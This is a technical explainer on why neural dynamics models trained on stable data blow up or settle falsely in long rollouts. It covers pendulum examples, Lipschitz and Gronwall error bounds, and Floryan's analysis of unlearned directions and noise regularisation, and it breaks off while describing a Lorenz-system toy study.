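# Why neural network dynamics models trained on stable data can become unstable under long-horizon prediction

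## What a learned dynamics model is and what counts as instability

A dynamics model is a function that gives a system's next state, or its rate of change, from its current state. Such functions traditionally came from the laws of physics, but researchers now also fit neural networks to recorded or simulated motion and use them to forecast the weather or control robots. A long forecast requires feeding the network its own output repeatedly, and some networks that predict a single step almost perfectly fail badly at long forecasts. The predicted state grows without limit, or comes to rest where the real system never would, even though every training trajectory settled down or stayed within bounds. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) reports an early case with simulated pendulums, in which an ordinary network's error kept growing while the true motion died away.

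### A pendulum and its model

A damped pendulum, meaning a weight that swings on a rigid rod with some friction, is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Its state is a pair of numbers: the angle θ from the hanging position and the angular velocity v. The angle alone would not do, because a pendulum passing through the bottom may be moving left or right. After division by the pendulum's mass and squared length, the equation of motion that Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, uses becomes

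dθ/dt = v

dv/dt = −(g/l) sin θ − c v

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the rod and c the strength of the damping. This is a differential equation, a rule that gives the rate of change at every state. A trajectory is the path of states that follows from one starting state. For a damped pendulum it is a spiral in the plane of angle and velocity, winding in towards rest.

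A network can learn this motion in two ways. It can learn the rate of change of the state, and a numerical solver then adds up many small changes to move the state forward. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced this construction, the neural ODE, for the hidden state inside a network, and it also applies directly to physical states. Alternatively, the network can learn a one-step map from the current angle and velocity to the angle and velocity a fixed time later. A neural ODE together with its solver is also a one-step map, so the two approaches are similar in use.

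*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) describes the usual training objective, which penalises the one-step error on pairs of consecutive states. This is the error of a single prediction made from a true state. Such training is teacher forcing, because the model never receives its own output as input. A rollout starts from one true state, and every later input is the model's own previous prediction. The rollout error is the distance between the predicted and true states after many such steps.

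Training can also include short rollouts. The training horizon is the number of steps the model runs on its own outputs before the training program computes the loss, so a horizon of one is teacher forcing. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) trains neural ODEs for a two-body orbit with horizons of two and five steps, while *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models* (2026) uses horizons of up to 50 steps for a model of sugar metabolism in yeast. *TRACE* (2026), a simulator of granular material, is trained first with teacher forcing and then with rollouts.

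Rollouts usually run far beyond any of these horizons. Köhler points out that such long rollouts test two abilities that people often conflate: applying the model more times in a row than in training, and handling states that training never covered.

### Equilibria and the tests for stability

An equilibrium is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. In a differential equation, the rate of change is zero there, and in a one-step map, the output equals the input. The pendulum has two equilibria, hanging straight down and balanced straight up, both with zero velocity. After a small push, the hanging pendulum returns to its equilibrium, while the balanced one falls.

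The hanging position is locally stable: trajectories that start near enough stay near and eventually reach it. The starts from which they do so form its basin of attraction. An equilibrium is globally stable if the basin is the entire state space, which is not quite true of the pendulum, because one placed exactly upright and at rest stays there. Exponential stability adds a speed. With x measured from the equilibrium, it requires

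‖x(t)‖ ≤ m ‖x(0)‖ e^(−αt)

for some positive constants m and α, so that the distance shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential. It too comes in a local version and a global one.

An attractor is the set of states towards which trajectories settle. For the damped pendulum, it is a single point. For other systems, such as the weather, it is a bounded region in which the motion continues indefinitely.

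*Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, derives an exact stability test for linear systems in both discrete and continuous time. The test uses the eigenvalues of the system's matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix scales vectors along certain directions. In discrete time, k steps multiply such a vector by λ^k, which decays to zero only if the absolute value of λ is below 1, so all eigenvalues must lie inside the unit circle of the complex plane. In continuous time, the factor after time t is e^(λt), which decays to zero only if the real part of λ is negative. The two conditions agree because sampling a continuous system every Δt seconds turns each eigenvalue λ into e^(λΔt), whose absolute value is below 1 exactly when the real part of λ is negative.

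The pendulum is nearly linear close to an equilibrium. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to each component of the state, describes its motion there and shows how a small error stretches or shrinks. For a one-metre rod with damping of 0.5 per second, the eigenvalues at the bottom are about −0.25 ± 3.12i, so the pendulum oscillates while its amplitude decays like e^(−0.25t). At the top they are about 2.89 and −3.39. Because one is positive and the other negative, the top is a saddle, as a course text from Stephen F. Austin State University (2020) shows for any rod length and any damping.

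A learned model also has a Jacobian, and Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, stress that the relevant derivatives are those with respect to the state. Machine-learning software normally computes derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but those are used for training and do not describe how errors grow in a rollout. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the Jacobian's eigenvalues. If a one-step map has a spectral radius above 1 at an equilibrium, the model pushes nearby states away. If it is below 1, errors eventually die out, though Ainslie and colleagues note that they can grow for a while first, depending on their direction.

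Two further ideas apply beyond a single neighbourhood. The first is contraction, the property that any two nearby trajectories approach each other. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) includes a theorem that all trajectories of a contracting system converge exponentially to one another, wherever they start. A differential equation is contracting if the symmetric part of its Jacobian (the average of the matrix and its transpose) is negative definite everywhere. This property is demanding because, as *Learning Contracting Vector Fields For Stable Imitation Learning* (2018) notes, a system contracting over its whole state space can have at most one equilibrium. A pendulum does not qualify because it has two equilibria, hanging at rest and balanced upright, and trajectories that start at them never get closer.

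A Lyapunov function is an energy-like function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and falls along every trajectory. If one exists, the state must converge to the equilibrium. The pendulum's own energy does not quite qualify, because it falls at a rate proportional to v², which is zero for an instant at the end of each swing. Dahleh and colleagues observe that the pendulum cannot stay at zero velocity anywhere except at its two equilibria, so it must still end at one of them. They also give a function that does qualify near the bottom, ½v² + ½(θ + v)² + 2(1 − cos θ), for units in which g/l and c both equal 1. Its rate of change is −(v² + θ sin θ), which is strictly negative everywhere near the bottom except at the bottom itself.

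### Stable data and four failures with one name

Stable data are trajectories of a system that settles or stays bounded, as most physical systems with friction or other losses do. *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* (Floryan, 2024) describes how the state usually approaches a set quickly and then never leaves it, and almost all measurements come from that set. A model fitted to stable data is not necessarily stable itself. *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* (2026) notes that a model can be highly accurate on both its training and test data and still fail to reach the equilibrium from some other initial state.

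"Instability" is a looser word, and the literature uses it for at least four different things.

Blow-up is unbounded growth of the predicted state, but studies define its onset differently. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, date it from the first 30-day window in which the most extreme value on the globe grows exponentially, whereas *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts of AI weather* (2026) dates it from the first value that is not a finite number. The second date can come well after the first, so failure times from different studies are not directly comparable.

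Other rollouts stay finite but are still wrong, because the model drifts or settles into a false equilibrium. Lehmann and colleagues ran the weather model Pangu-Weather for two years, and none of the nine variables they followed blew up. But its surface temperatures lost their seasonal cycle after 126 days, and the predicted global state stopped changing, which a test for infinite values would not detect. False settling can also look like good behaviour. A mass on a frictionless spring should oscillate forever, but in the experiments of *LeHami* (2026) two unconstrained predictors shrank the oscillation, and this loss of amplitude made up 79 and 83 per cent of their position error.

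Chaos causes a loss of accuracy that no model can avoid. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states separate on average like e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Even a perfect model would lose the true trajectory if it started from a slightly wrong measurement, and cutting the initial error tenfold would extend accurate prediction by only about 2.3/λ units of time. An accurate model has to reproduce this stretching, and *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) gives the minimum as e^(λΔt) per step. A large rollout error is therefore weak evidence of a bad model for such systems. A better test is whether the rollout stays on the right attractor. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) therefore evaluates climate emulators by their long-run statistics and their response to outside disturbances.

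In its fourth usage, "instability" refers to a problem in fitting the weights. When training runs through a rollout, gradients multiply from step to step and can become useless. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) reports that this disrupted training on every chaotic system it tested with one loss function, while training with a different loss on the same rollouts had no such problem.

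The discussion below concerns blow-up and false settling or drift, because in both the model produces behaviour that the real system lacks. *How more data can hurt* (Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius, 2024) shows how this differs from losing track, using a damped pendulum that swings over three magnets. The pendulum always comes to rest at one of the three, and small differences in how it starts can change which one. The model was a regression on the present and previous states, not a deep network. When fitted to 100 trajectories, it sent about 20 per cent of starts to the wrong magnet. This was a tracking error, because the predicted pendulum still came to rest somewhere a real one could. When fitted to 1,000 trajectories, the model predicted single steps much better, but every rollout went to infinity.

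### A one-step error of 2 per cent

For the pendulum with the numbers given earlier, a small one-step error is enough to do this. Its small swings decay like e^(−0.25t), so the amplitude is multiplied by about 0.99 between camera frames 0.04 seconds apart. Suppose a model learns 1.01 instead. Its one-step error is about 2 per cent, which would be invisible on most plots. The table follows the amplitude from a starting value of 1 and includes a second model that learned 0.97.

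| Steps | True multiplier 0.99 | Learned multiplier 1.01 | Learned multiplier 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 145 | 0.0000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | about 21,000 | practically 0 |

After 1,000 steps, or 40 seconds, the real pendulum has almost stopped. The first model predicts that a one-degree swing has grown to 21,000 degrees, about 58 full turns. The second model makes one-step errors of exactly the same size, so the two models have the same squared one-step loss. But its rollout error peaks at no more than 0.39 of the starting amplitude and then decays towards zero. The rollouts differ because the multiplier is above 1 in the first model and below 1 in the second. Training on more frames of the same swing would be of limited help, because the one-step error is proportional to the amplitude. By step 500 the amplitude has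 fallen to 0.00013 of its starting value, so later frames add almost nothing to the loss.

A real network is not linear, so the growth need not go on forever. Suppose the faulty model were x → 1.01x − x³ instead. It has the same wrong multiplier at the true equilibrium, zero, so small amplitudes still grow. But the cubic term slows the growth, and the prediction settles at a false equilibrium, 0.1 or −0.1, instead of blowing up.

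## Mathematical bounds on how one-step errors grow in a rollout

The growth in the pendulum table came from one number, the factor by which each model multiplied the amplitude at every step. A nonlinear network has no single factor, since it stretches errors more in some places and directions than in others. It may still have a worst case. A map g has Lipschitz constant L if

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

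for every pair of states a and b, so one application of g never increases the distance between two states more than L-fold. For a smooth map, the smallest such L is the greatest stretching that the Jacobian produces anywhere. Together with the one-step error, this constant limits how far a rollout can stray.

### The error recursion

Write f for the true one-step map and g for the learned one. After n steps the true state is xₙ and the predicted state is yₙ, so the rollout error is eₙ = ‖yₙ − xₙ‖. One step later the prediction is g(yₙ) and the truth is f(xₙ). To compare them, insert g(xₙ), the prediction that the model would make from the true state:

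eₙ₊₁ ≤ ‖g(yₙ) − g(xₙ)‖ + ‖g(xₙ) − f(xₙ)‖ ≤ L eₙ + δ

The new error is at most the old error passed through the model, plus a fresh one-step error of at most δ. Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, a paper on dynamics models that combine explicit formulas with a neural network, applies this recursion n times. For a rollout that starts from the true state, the result is

eₙ ≤ δ (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)) = δ (L^n − 1)/(L − 1)

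or simply nδ when L = 1. An error e₀ in the starting state adds L^n e₀ to the bound.

The next table gives the bound for a one-step error of δ = 0.001.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.0105 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | about 2,100 |

With L = 0.9, earlier errors shrink at each step, and the total never exceeds δ/(1 − L) = 0.01, however long the rollout. With L = 1, earlier errors don't shrink, and the bound reaches 1 after 1,000 steps. With L = 1.01, it reaches about 2,100. The bounds for L = 1 and L = 1.01 are almost identical after ten steps, so a short test would barely reveal the difference.

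### The model's constant or the system's

The recursion works equally well with a different term in the middle. Inserting f(yₙ) instead of g(xₙ) gives

eₙ₊₁ ≤ ‖g(yₙ) − f(yₙ)‖ + ‖f(yₙ) − f(xₙ)‖

In this form, the old error passes through the true system, so L is the true system's Lipschitz constant, but the one-step error has to be small at yₙ, a state the model predicted. *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) uses this form. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) combines both forms to show that if the one-step error is at most δ at every state, the bound holds with the smaller of the model's and the true system's constants. The theorem also covers random dynamics, using a distance between probability distributions instead of a distance between states.

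Suppose the true system shrinks the distance between any two states to at most 0.9 of its previous value at each step. A model whose one-step error stays below 0.001 along its own rollout then remains within 0.01 of the true trajectory forever, whatever the model's Jacobian. By the same inequality, a rollout that is 5 units from the true trajectory must include a one-step error of more than 0.5. Blow-up in such a system therefore requires large one-step errors at states the rollout reached. This happened in the pendulum model with the multiplier 1.01, whose one-step error grew with the prediction, so no fixed δ bounded it over the whole rollout.

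For chaotic systems, however, both constants exceed 1, so the bound grows exponentially even for a good model.

### Continuous time

A neural ODE accumulates error continuously. Let ε be the largest difference between the learned and true rates of change, L the Lipschitz constant of the learned rate of change, and t the elapsed time. The rollout error e(t) then grows at a rate of at most ε + L e(t). Howard (2025), in *The Gronwall Inequality*, multiplies an inequality of this kind by e^(−Lt) and integrates it. For two trajectories with the same start, this leads to

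e(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

which is the form that *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* derives for neural ODEs. It is the discrete bound in another guise. Over one time step Δt, the multiplier is e^(LΔt) and the fresh error is at most (ε/L)(e^(LΔt) − 1), and putting these into the discrete formula gives back the continuous one exactly.

The Lipschitz constant of a rate of change cannot be negative, so this bound grows without limit even for very stable equations. Suppose the true equation is dx/dt = −x and the learned one is dx/dt = −x + 0.001. Then L = 1 and ε = 0.001, and after 10 units of time the bound is about 22, while the actual error is just under 0.001 and never gets larger. The bound is this loose because L leaves out the minus sign. It measures how strongly the rate of change depends on the state, but not whether that dependence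 pulls trajectories together or pushes them apart.

If the learned equation is contracting, meaning that distances between its trajectories shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct), the bound regains its negative term. The error e(t) then grows at a rate of at most ε − c e(t), so it can never exceed ε/c. For the example, this gives 0.001, which is correct.

### Upper limits, and where they apply

All of these formulas describe a worst case, in which every one-step error points in the most damaging direction and the model amplifies it by the largest possible factor. Rollouts can reach this worst case. Asadi and colleagues show that their bound is exact for linear deterministic models, and a model that adds 0.001 at every step to the true map x → 1.01x ends up about 2,100 away from the true trajectory after 1,000 steps. But errors can cancel. With the true map x → x, one-step errors of 0.001 that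 alternate in sign never produce a rollout error above 0.001, and errors with independent random signs typically add up to about 0.03 after 1,000 steps, when the bound is 1. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) presents the geometric growth of the bound for L > 1 as a formal explanation of compounding error. That seems too strong, because the actual error can stay small while the bound grows.

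The Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute. *Jacobian Regularization* cites a 2019 proof by Scaman and Virmaux that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) instead measures a stretching factor and treats it as a practical monitor, not as a certified constant for the whole state space.

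A more serious gap is that training minimises an average error over recorded states, whereas δ in the bound is the maximum error over the states that matter for the rollout. A root-mean-square error of 0.001 over 10,000 states is compatible with an error of 0.1 at one state and zero at the others. The average also excludes errors at states outside the recordings.

Proofs deal with this by assumption. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes a small one-step error on a set that contains every state and action the rollouts visit. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the "rollout region" and concludes that one-step training controls planning only indirectly. *ATLAS* (2026) assumes less about the error, requiring it to be small only at the true states, and new recordings could check this. But its proof also requires the model's Lipschitz constant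 to hold at the predicted states. Either way, the guarantee depends on how the model behaves at states that may not have been recorded, and stable trajectories miss many such states even close to the data.

Howard points out a similar difficulty for differential equations. The mismatch between two equations has to be small only along one solution, but if that solution is unknown, the safe alternative is to require a small mismatch everywhere.

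### Small errors in value, large errors in slope

Even a model that is accurate at every state can have the wrong derivatives. Let the true map be 0.5x and the learned map

g(x) = 0.5x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

If the true system maps x to 0.5x and the learned model maps x to 0.5x + 0.001 sin(1000x), their one-step predictions from the same state never differ by more than 0.001. However, the slope of the learned map is 0.5 + cos(1000x), which is 1.5 at zero. The model's equilibrium there is locally unstable because each step enlarges a small displacement by about half, whereas the true system halves it.

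The predictions remain bounded, however. The size of the next state is at most 0.001 plus half the size of the current state, so a prediction within 0.002 of zero stays there, and predictions from farther away approach that interval. Inside the interval, the rollout leaves zero and settles at a false equilibrium near 0.0019 or −0.0019. This is a small-scale case of false settling and would be harmless for most purposes.

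The theorem of Asadi and colleagues explains the mismatch between slope and outcome. After 100 steps, the error bound is about 800 trillion with the model's own constant of 1.5, but 0.002 with the true system's constant of 0.5. The smaller bound applies because the one-step error is small everywhere, including at the states the model reaches. Local instability leads to blow-up only if the model keeps pushing the state outwards far from the equilibrium. Because the true system contracts, the model's one-step error would then have to keep growing.

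The sine is a contrived example, but the same mismatch between value and derivative errors appears in trained models. In the experiments of *Jacobian Regularization*, the neural ODEs with the worst rollouts had smaller errors in value but larger errors in their Jacobians than those trained over a longer horizon.

### When a model inherits stability

If a model is close to the true system in both value and derivative, stability near an equilibrium does carry over. Suppose that within distance r of a true equilibrium, the true map shrinks distances by a factor of a, with a < 1. Suppose also that the learned map differs from it there by at most δ in value and at most η in derivative. The model's Lipschitz constant in this region is then at most a + η. A state in the region moves to within (a + η)r + δ of the true equilibrium, which is no more than r as long as

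a + η < 1 and δ ≤ (1 − a − η) r

So a rollout never leaves the region once it is inside. The contraction mapping theorem, stated in the lecture notes *Contracting maps and fixed point theorems*, then guarantees that the model has exactly one equilibrium in the region and that every rollout starting there converges to it exponentially fast. With a = 0.9, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the model's equilibrium lies within δ/(1 − a − η) = 0.02 of the true one. In the sine example η is 1, so this argument does not apply.

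Liverani's *Behaviour Close to a Generic Fixed Point* (2007) sets the corresponding result for differential equations as an exercise. If two rates of change are close in value and derivative, and one has an equilibrium with an invertible Jacobian, the other has an equilibrium nearby with a similar Jacobian. Eigenvalues vary continuously with the entries of a matrix, so if they all have negative real parts, they still do after a small enough change. Liverani then shows that nearby solutions of the full nonlinear equation converge exponentially. Shub's textbook *Global Stability of Dynamical Systems* (1987) is more general and includes equilibria that attract in some directions and repel in others. It also measures closeness by both values and derivatives.

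An error can shift the equilibrium unless the error vanishes there. Pearson's *Nonlinear Systems, 3rd edition*, a control textbook, also distinguishes vanishing from nonvanishing perturbations in its chapter on perturbed systems.

The result is local, so a model that satisfies it can still have false equilibria or diverge elsewhere. It also guarantees stability only for small model errors when the system settles slowly. The pendulum's multiplier of 0.99 leaves a margin of only 0.01 before swings start to grow, so an error of 0.02 in the learned multiplier was enough to make the model unstable. A multiplier of 0.5 would leave a margin of 0.5, which is 25 times that error.

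### Temporary growth and orthogonality

The spectral radius of a matrix equals its Lipschitz constant when its eigenvectors are orthogonal. Otherwise the Lipschitz constant can be much larger, and errors can grow for a time before they decay, even if every eigenvalue has magnitude below one.

The pendulum's own distance from equilibrium can grow before it shrinks. When released from rest at 0.1 radians from the bottom, the pendulum passes the bottom half a second later at about 0.28 radians per second. Its distance from equilibrium, treating angle and velocity as plain numbers, has then nearly tripled, even though both eigenvalues have negative real parts. Exponential stability allows this growth through the constant in its definition, which Yao's *Lyapunov Stability* requires only to be finite.

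For the pendulum the growth is largely a matter of units. Another of Liverani's exercises asks for a proof that whenever all eigenvalues have negative real parts, some other way of measuring distance makes the linear system approach equilibrium steadily. But the choice of measure does not remove the practical problem. Consider a one-step map with the Jacobian

| | Effect of component 1 | Effect of component 2 |
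|---|---|---|
| New component 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| New component 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, and its eigenvectors are less than one degree apart. An error of 0.01 in component 2 becomes an error of about 0.27 in component 1 after six steps, and it takes 44 steps to fall below 0.01 again. In a linear system, this growth only delays the error's decay. In a nonlinear model, it may carry the prediction out of the basin of attraction or into states the training data don't cover, where the eigenvalues at the equilibrium no longer describe the dynamics. If a new error of 0.001 enters component 2 at every step, the error in component 1 builds up to 0.5, fifty times the 0.01 obtained by using the spectral radius as L.

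The eigenvalues also overstate how much error in the derivatives the model can tolerate. The spectral radius is 0.9, which is 0.1 below the stability limit, but changing the zero in the matrix to 0.003 raises it to 1.03. A learned Jacobian can therefore be correct to within 0.003 in every entry and still make a stable equilibrium unstable. Measuring component 1 in units 200 times as large would lower the Lipschitz constant of the original matrix to about 0.91, so that the inheritance argument applies, but the error of 0.003 would become 0.6.

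## Why stable trajectories leave some directions of the dynamics unlearned

The bounds above require a small one-step error at every state that a rollout reaches, but training reduces that error only at recorded states. The model's behavior at other states depends on how the training works. Floryan found an exact solution for the simplest case, in which a linear model learns a linear system by gradient descent.

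### Gradient descent on a linear system

Suppose that a state x with n components follows the rule x → Ax, where A is an unknown matrix. The model is another matrix, B, and the training data are m pairs, each consisting of a state x and its successor Ax. Gradient descent starts from random weights B(0) and reduces the mean squared one-step error. Write X for the matrix whose columns are the recorded states, and τ for training time, meaning the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. If the updates are small, the weights follow

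dB/dτ = (A − B) XXᵀ/(mn)

which has the solution

B(τ) = A + (B(0) − A) e^(−XXᵀτ/(mn))

The model starts with an error of B(0) − A, and the data determine how fast training removes it. If we take the axes along the principal directions of the data (the eigenvectors of XXᵀ), each column of B describes what the model does with a state that lies along one axis. The error in that column shrinks like e^(−s²τ/n), where s² is the mean square of the recorded states along that axis.

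If the data vary by about 1 along one axis and by about 0.01 along another, the two values of s² differ by a factor of 10,000. By the time training has removed 99 per cent of the initial error in the first column, it has removed less than 0.05 per cent in the second. Floryan suggests rescaling the data so that they vary equally in all directions, which would make the speeds equal. But a direction where s is exactly zero is unlearnable, because there is no variation to rescale. The exponential stays at 1, and the column keeps its random initial values however long training lasts.

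For a small example, let the true system multiply component 1 by 0.9 and component 2 by 0.5, and suppose that component 2 is zero in every recorded state. Training recovers the first column exactly. If the second column started at (0.3, 1.2), it stays there, and the finished model is

| | Effect of component 1 | Effect of component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New component 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| New component 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

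The model's training loss is zero, and so is its loss on any new recording in which component 2 is zero. But the true system halves a deviation in component 2 at every step, whereas the model enlarges it by a fifth, so an error of one millionth reaches 1 in about 76 steps. The entry 0.3 also carries the error into component 1, which ends up equally wrong. When the data lie along a slanted line instead of a coordinate axis, rounding is enough to start this growth. Single-precision rounding errors are about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and an error of that size takes only about 15 steps longer to reach 1.

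### How stability removes the information

Stable data often come close to having no variation in some directions, because almost all of them lie on the set where the system has settled. Floryan calls it ironic that the true system's stability can make the learned system unstable, by removing the information that training would need to replace the initial weights.

In the example, a state that starts one unit off the first axis is within a millionth of it after 20 steps. Suppose the motion along the axis never dies out and has a mean square of 1. Over a recording of 10,000 steps, the squares of component 1 add up to 10,000, and those of component 2 to about 1.33. Doubling the recording length doubles the first sum but leaves the second unchanged. A system that returned to the axis more slowly would be easier to learn, because more of its states would show the return.

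In general, let the data span r of the n directions. Because the system never leaves this set of states, the trained matrix has the block form

| | Effect of the r recorded directions | Effect of the others |
|---|---|---|
| New state, recorded directions | true values | initial weights |
| New state, other directions | 0 | initial weights |

The eigenvalues of such a matrix are those of its upper-left and lower-right blocks. The upper-left block's eigenvalues are correct, so the model's stability depends on the lower-right block, which training never changed.

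### Initial weights

Glorot initialisation, a standard method, draws each weight of an n × n matrix at random from a distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n. In the two-dimensional example, the lower-right block is a single number, and if it is drawn from a normal distribution, its absolute value exceeds 1 about 16 per cent of the time. For large n, Floryan cites a theorem that the eigenvalues of the block spread evenly over a disk of radius √((n − r)/n), where r is the number of directions the data cover. If the data cover three-quarters of the directions, the radius is 0.5 and instability is unlikely. If they cover only a small fraction, the radius is close to 1, and some eigenvalues of a finite matrix can fall outside the unit circle.

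A model of the rate of change, such as a neural ODE, is more likely to become unstable than a one-step map. Each eigenvalue of a Glorot matrix has a 50 per cent chance of having a positive real part, which means growth in continuous time. Weights near zero in a one-step map shrink a deviation almost to zero in a single step, whereas in a rate of change they leave it nearly unchanged, and their sign determines whether it slowly grows or decays. With two unlearnable directions, the chance that at least one grows is three in four. Floryan's analysis of this case approximates the solver by a single straight-line step between snapshots. It also predicts slower training, because the gradient contains a factor of Δt².

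Projection avoids the problem by deleting the components that the data do not cover. In the example, it sets component 2 to zero after every step. A nonlinear system usually settles on a curved set, so another model must first learn the shape of that set. Linot, Burby and colleagues (2022) note in *Stabilized Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Long-Time Forecasting of Dynamical Systems* that, in earlier work, neural ODEs captured the long-run behaviour of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic wave equation, only after such a reduction in dimension.

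Floryan also proposes starting from weights that are already stable. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, every eigenvalue of a matrix is at least as close to one of the diagonal entries as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If an n × n matrix has zeros on the diagonal and all other entries between −1/(n − 1) and 1/(n − 1), no eigenvalue can exceed 1 in absolute value. The absolute values in each column also add up to at most 1, so the matrix never lengthens a state, and the same eigenvalue bound holds for the untrained block even when the data directions are at an angle to the coordinate axes. Floryan also mentions a variant that rescales each row so that its absolute values add up to 1. This spreads the eigenvalues more widely, but the sums for some columns may then exceed 1, and the untrained block could in principle be unstable even though the full initial matrix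 is not.

A stable initialization is also only a guess about the unlearned directions. In the two-dimensional example, it would set the second multiplier to 0, when the true value is 0.5. This error wouldn't affect a long forecast of settled motion, but the model would wrongly predict how the system recovers from a push.

### Why added noise stabilises, and what it costs

Many researchers add random noise to the training data because it tends to stabilise rollouts. Floryan's model gives a reason. Take one direction, with true multiplier a, learned multiplier b, and independent noise of variance σ² in both the input and the target. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

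s²(a − b)² + σ²b² + σ²

The last term does not depend on b. The middle one penalises large weights, and the best b is a compromise:

b = a · SNR/(1 + SNR), where SNR = s²/σ²

In an unlearnable direction, s is zero, so only the penalty remains, and it drives the weights to zero. The noise therefore replaces the unstable initial values with strongly stable ones. In the learned directions, however, it makes the model decay too quickly. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 9, the model learns a multiplier of 0.81 instead of the true 0.9. After 20 steps, the true amplitude is 0.12 of its starting value and the model's is 0.015.

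This bias can make a model predict that motion dies out when it should persist. Noise of 1 per cent of the signal's amplitude gives an SNR of 10,000. The resulting bias hardly changes a single step, but over 1,000 steps an undamped linear oscillation loses about a tenth of its amplitude. Weaker noise causes less bias but erases the initial weights more slowly. The rate is σ²/n, so at an SNR of 10,000 erasing them takes about 10,000 times as long as learning the strong direction, and training that stops early may leave the instability in place.

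In continuous time, the learned rate has an additional bias of −1/(Δt(1 + SNR)). For the pendulum filmed every 0.04 seconds, an SNR of 99 in both angle and velocity would add about −0.25 per second, roughly doubling the rate at which the swings decay. In unlearnable directions, the learned rate becomes −1/Δt, or −25 per second. Taking snapshots more often therefore makes the learned dynamics more stable but also more biased.

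The formula is approximate when the noise is a single fixed set of measurement errors. The exact solution is a product containing the inverse of a random matrix, and Floryan averages the factors separately, which is not generally the same as averaging the product. The difference should be small when there are many more snapshots than dimensions. It matters even less when synthetic noise is redrawn at every update, because training then works on the averaged loss directly.

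In *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of adding noise to training inputs on models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which is nonlinear. They used reservoir computers, recurrent networks with fixed random internal weights in which training adjusts only the output weights. Without regularisation, the models were unstable. With input noise, their rollouts appeared stable indefinitely and had nearly the right long-run statistics. A deterministic penalty that imitates the average effect of many small noise samples also worked, which is consistent with the idea that noise helps through its effect on the averaged loss rather than through its randomness. Wikner and colleagues' explanation is that noisy inputs lie off the attractor, so the model learns to pull such states back. They call this reasoning only heuristic,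 because training uses true inputs plus noise, whereas a rollout uses the model's own outputs.

Floryan suggests adding noise only in the unlearnable directions. In the two-dimensional example this leaves 0.9 untouched and sets the second column to zero, so the stability costs nothing in the learned direction. Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Score Manifold*, do something close to this for models that generate video and physical fields. They displace training states at right angles to the recorded path and change the targets so that the model should bring each state back at a chosen rate λ. If the learned rate of change is wrong by at most ε across the path, they prove that the distance from the path stays below

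e^(−λt) × (initial distance) + ε/λ

as long as the state remains in a tube around the path. The second term is the same limit as for a contracting equation. However, λ is the designer's choice and not a property of the system. Directions at right angles to one path may also lie within the attractor, where a chaotic system should push trajectories apart. Tauberschmidt and colleagues warn that the correction can pull states towards the wrong path, and they add a hidden variable to tell the model which future it is following.

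The bias comes from the targets. Noise training teaches the model to map a displaced state x + ν to Ax, the future of the original state, but the true system would send it to A(x + ν). With the second target, the linear model would recover A exactly, including the 0.5 in the direction that the recordings missed. *Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for turbulence. One step of the true flow shrinks small-scale random noise to 0.417 of its size, so the original future is a tolerable target. It shrinks the errors a trained network makes only to 0.94 of their size, so for those errors the original future is wrong by almost the whole displacement. Computing the correct target, however, requires running the true system from the displaced state.

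### From linear models to neural networks

Floryan extends the analysis to nonlinear networks by analogy, noting that networks model low-energy motion poorly and that both projection and noise stabilise them in practice. The analogy is incomplete because a deep network uses the same weights in every direction, so training on recorded states also changes its output at states outside the training data. The linear argument still shows that the data do not determine the dynamics at those states, but it no longer shows that the initial weights determine them.

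*A toy model to investigate stability of AI-based dynamical systems* (Balogh, Saint-Martin and Ribes, 2021) comes closest to testing the argument directly. It starts with the Lorenz system, three equations whose chaotic motion stays on a bounded attractor. It then adds variables that decay, each following dz/dt = −z, and rotates the axes at random so that the network's inputs do not separate the added variables from the original three. The added variables fall below a millionth of their starting values within the first 14 of the training orbit's 500 time units. The orbit supplied 10,000 states.

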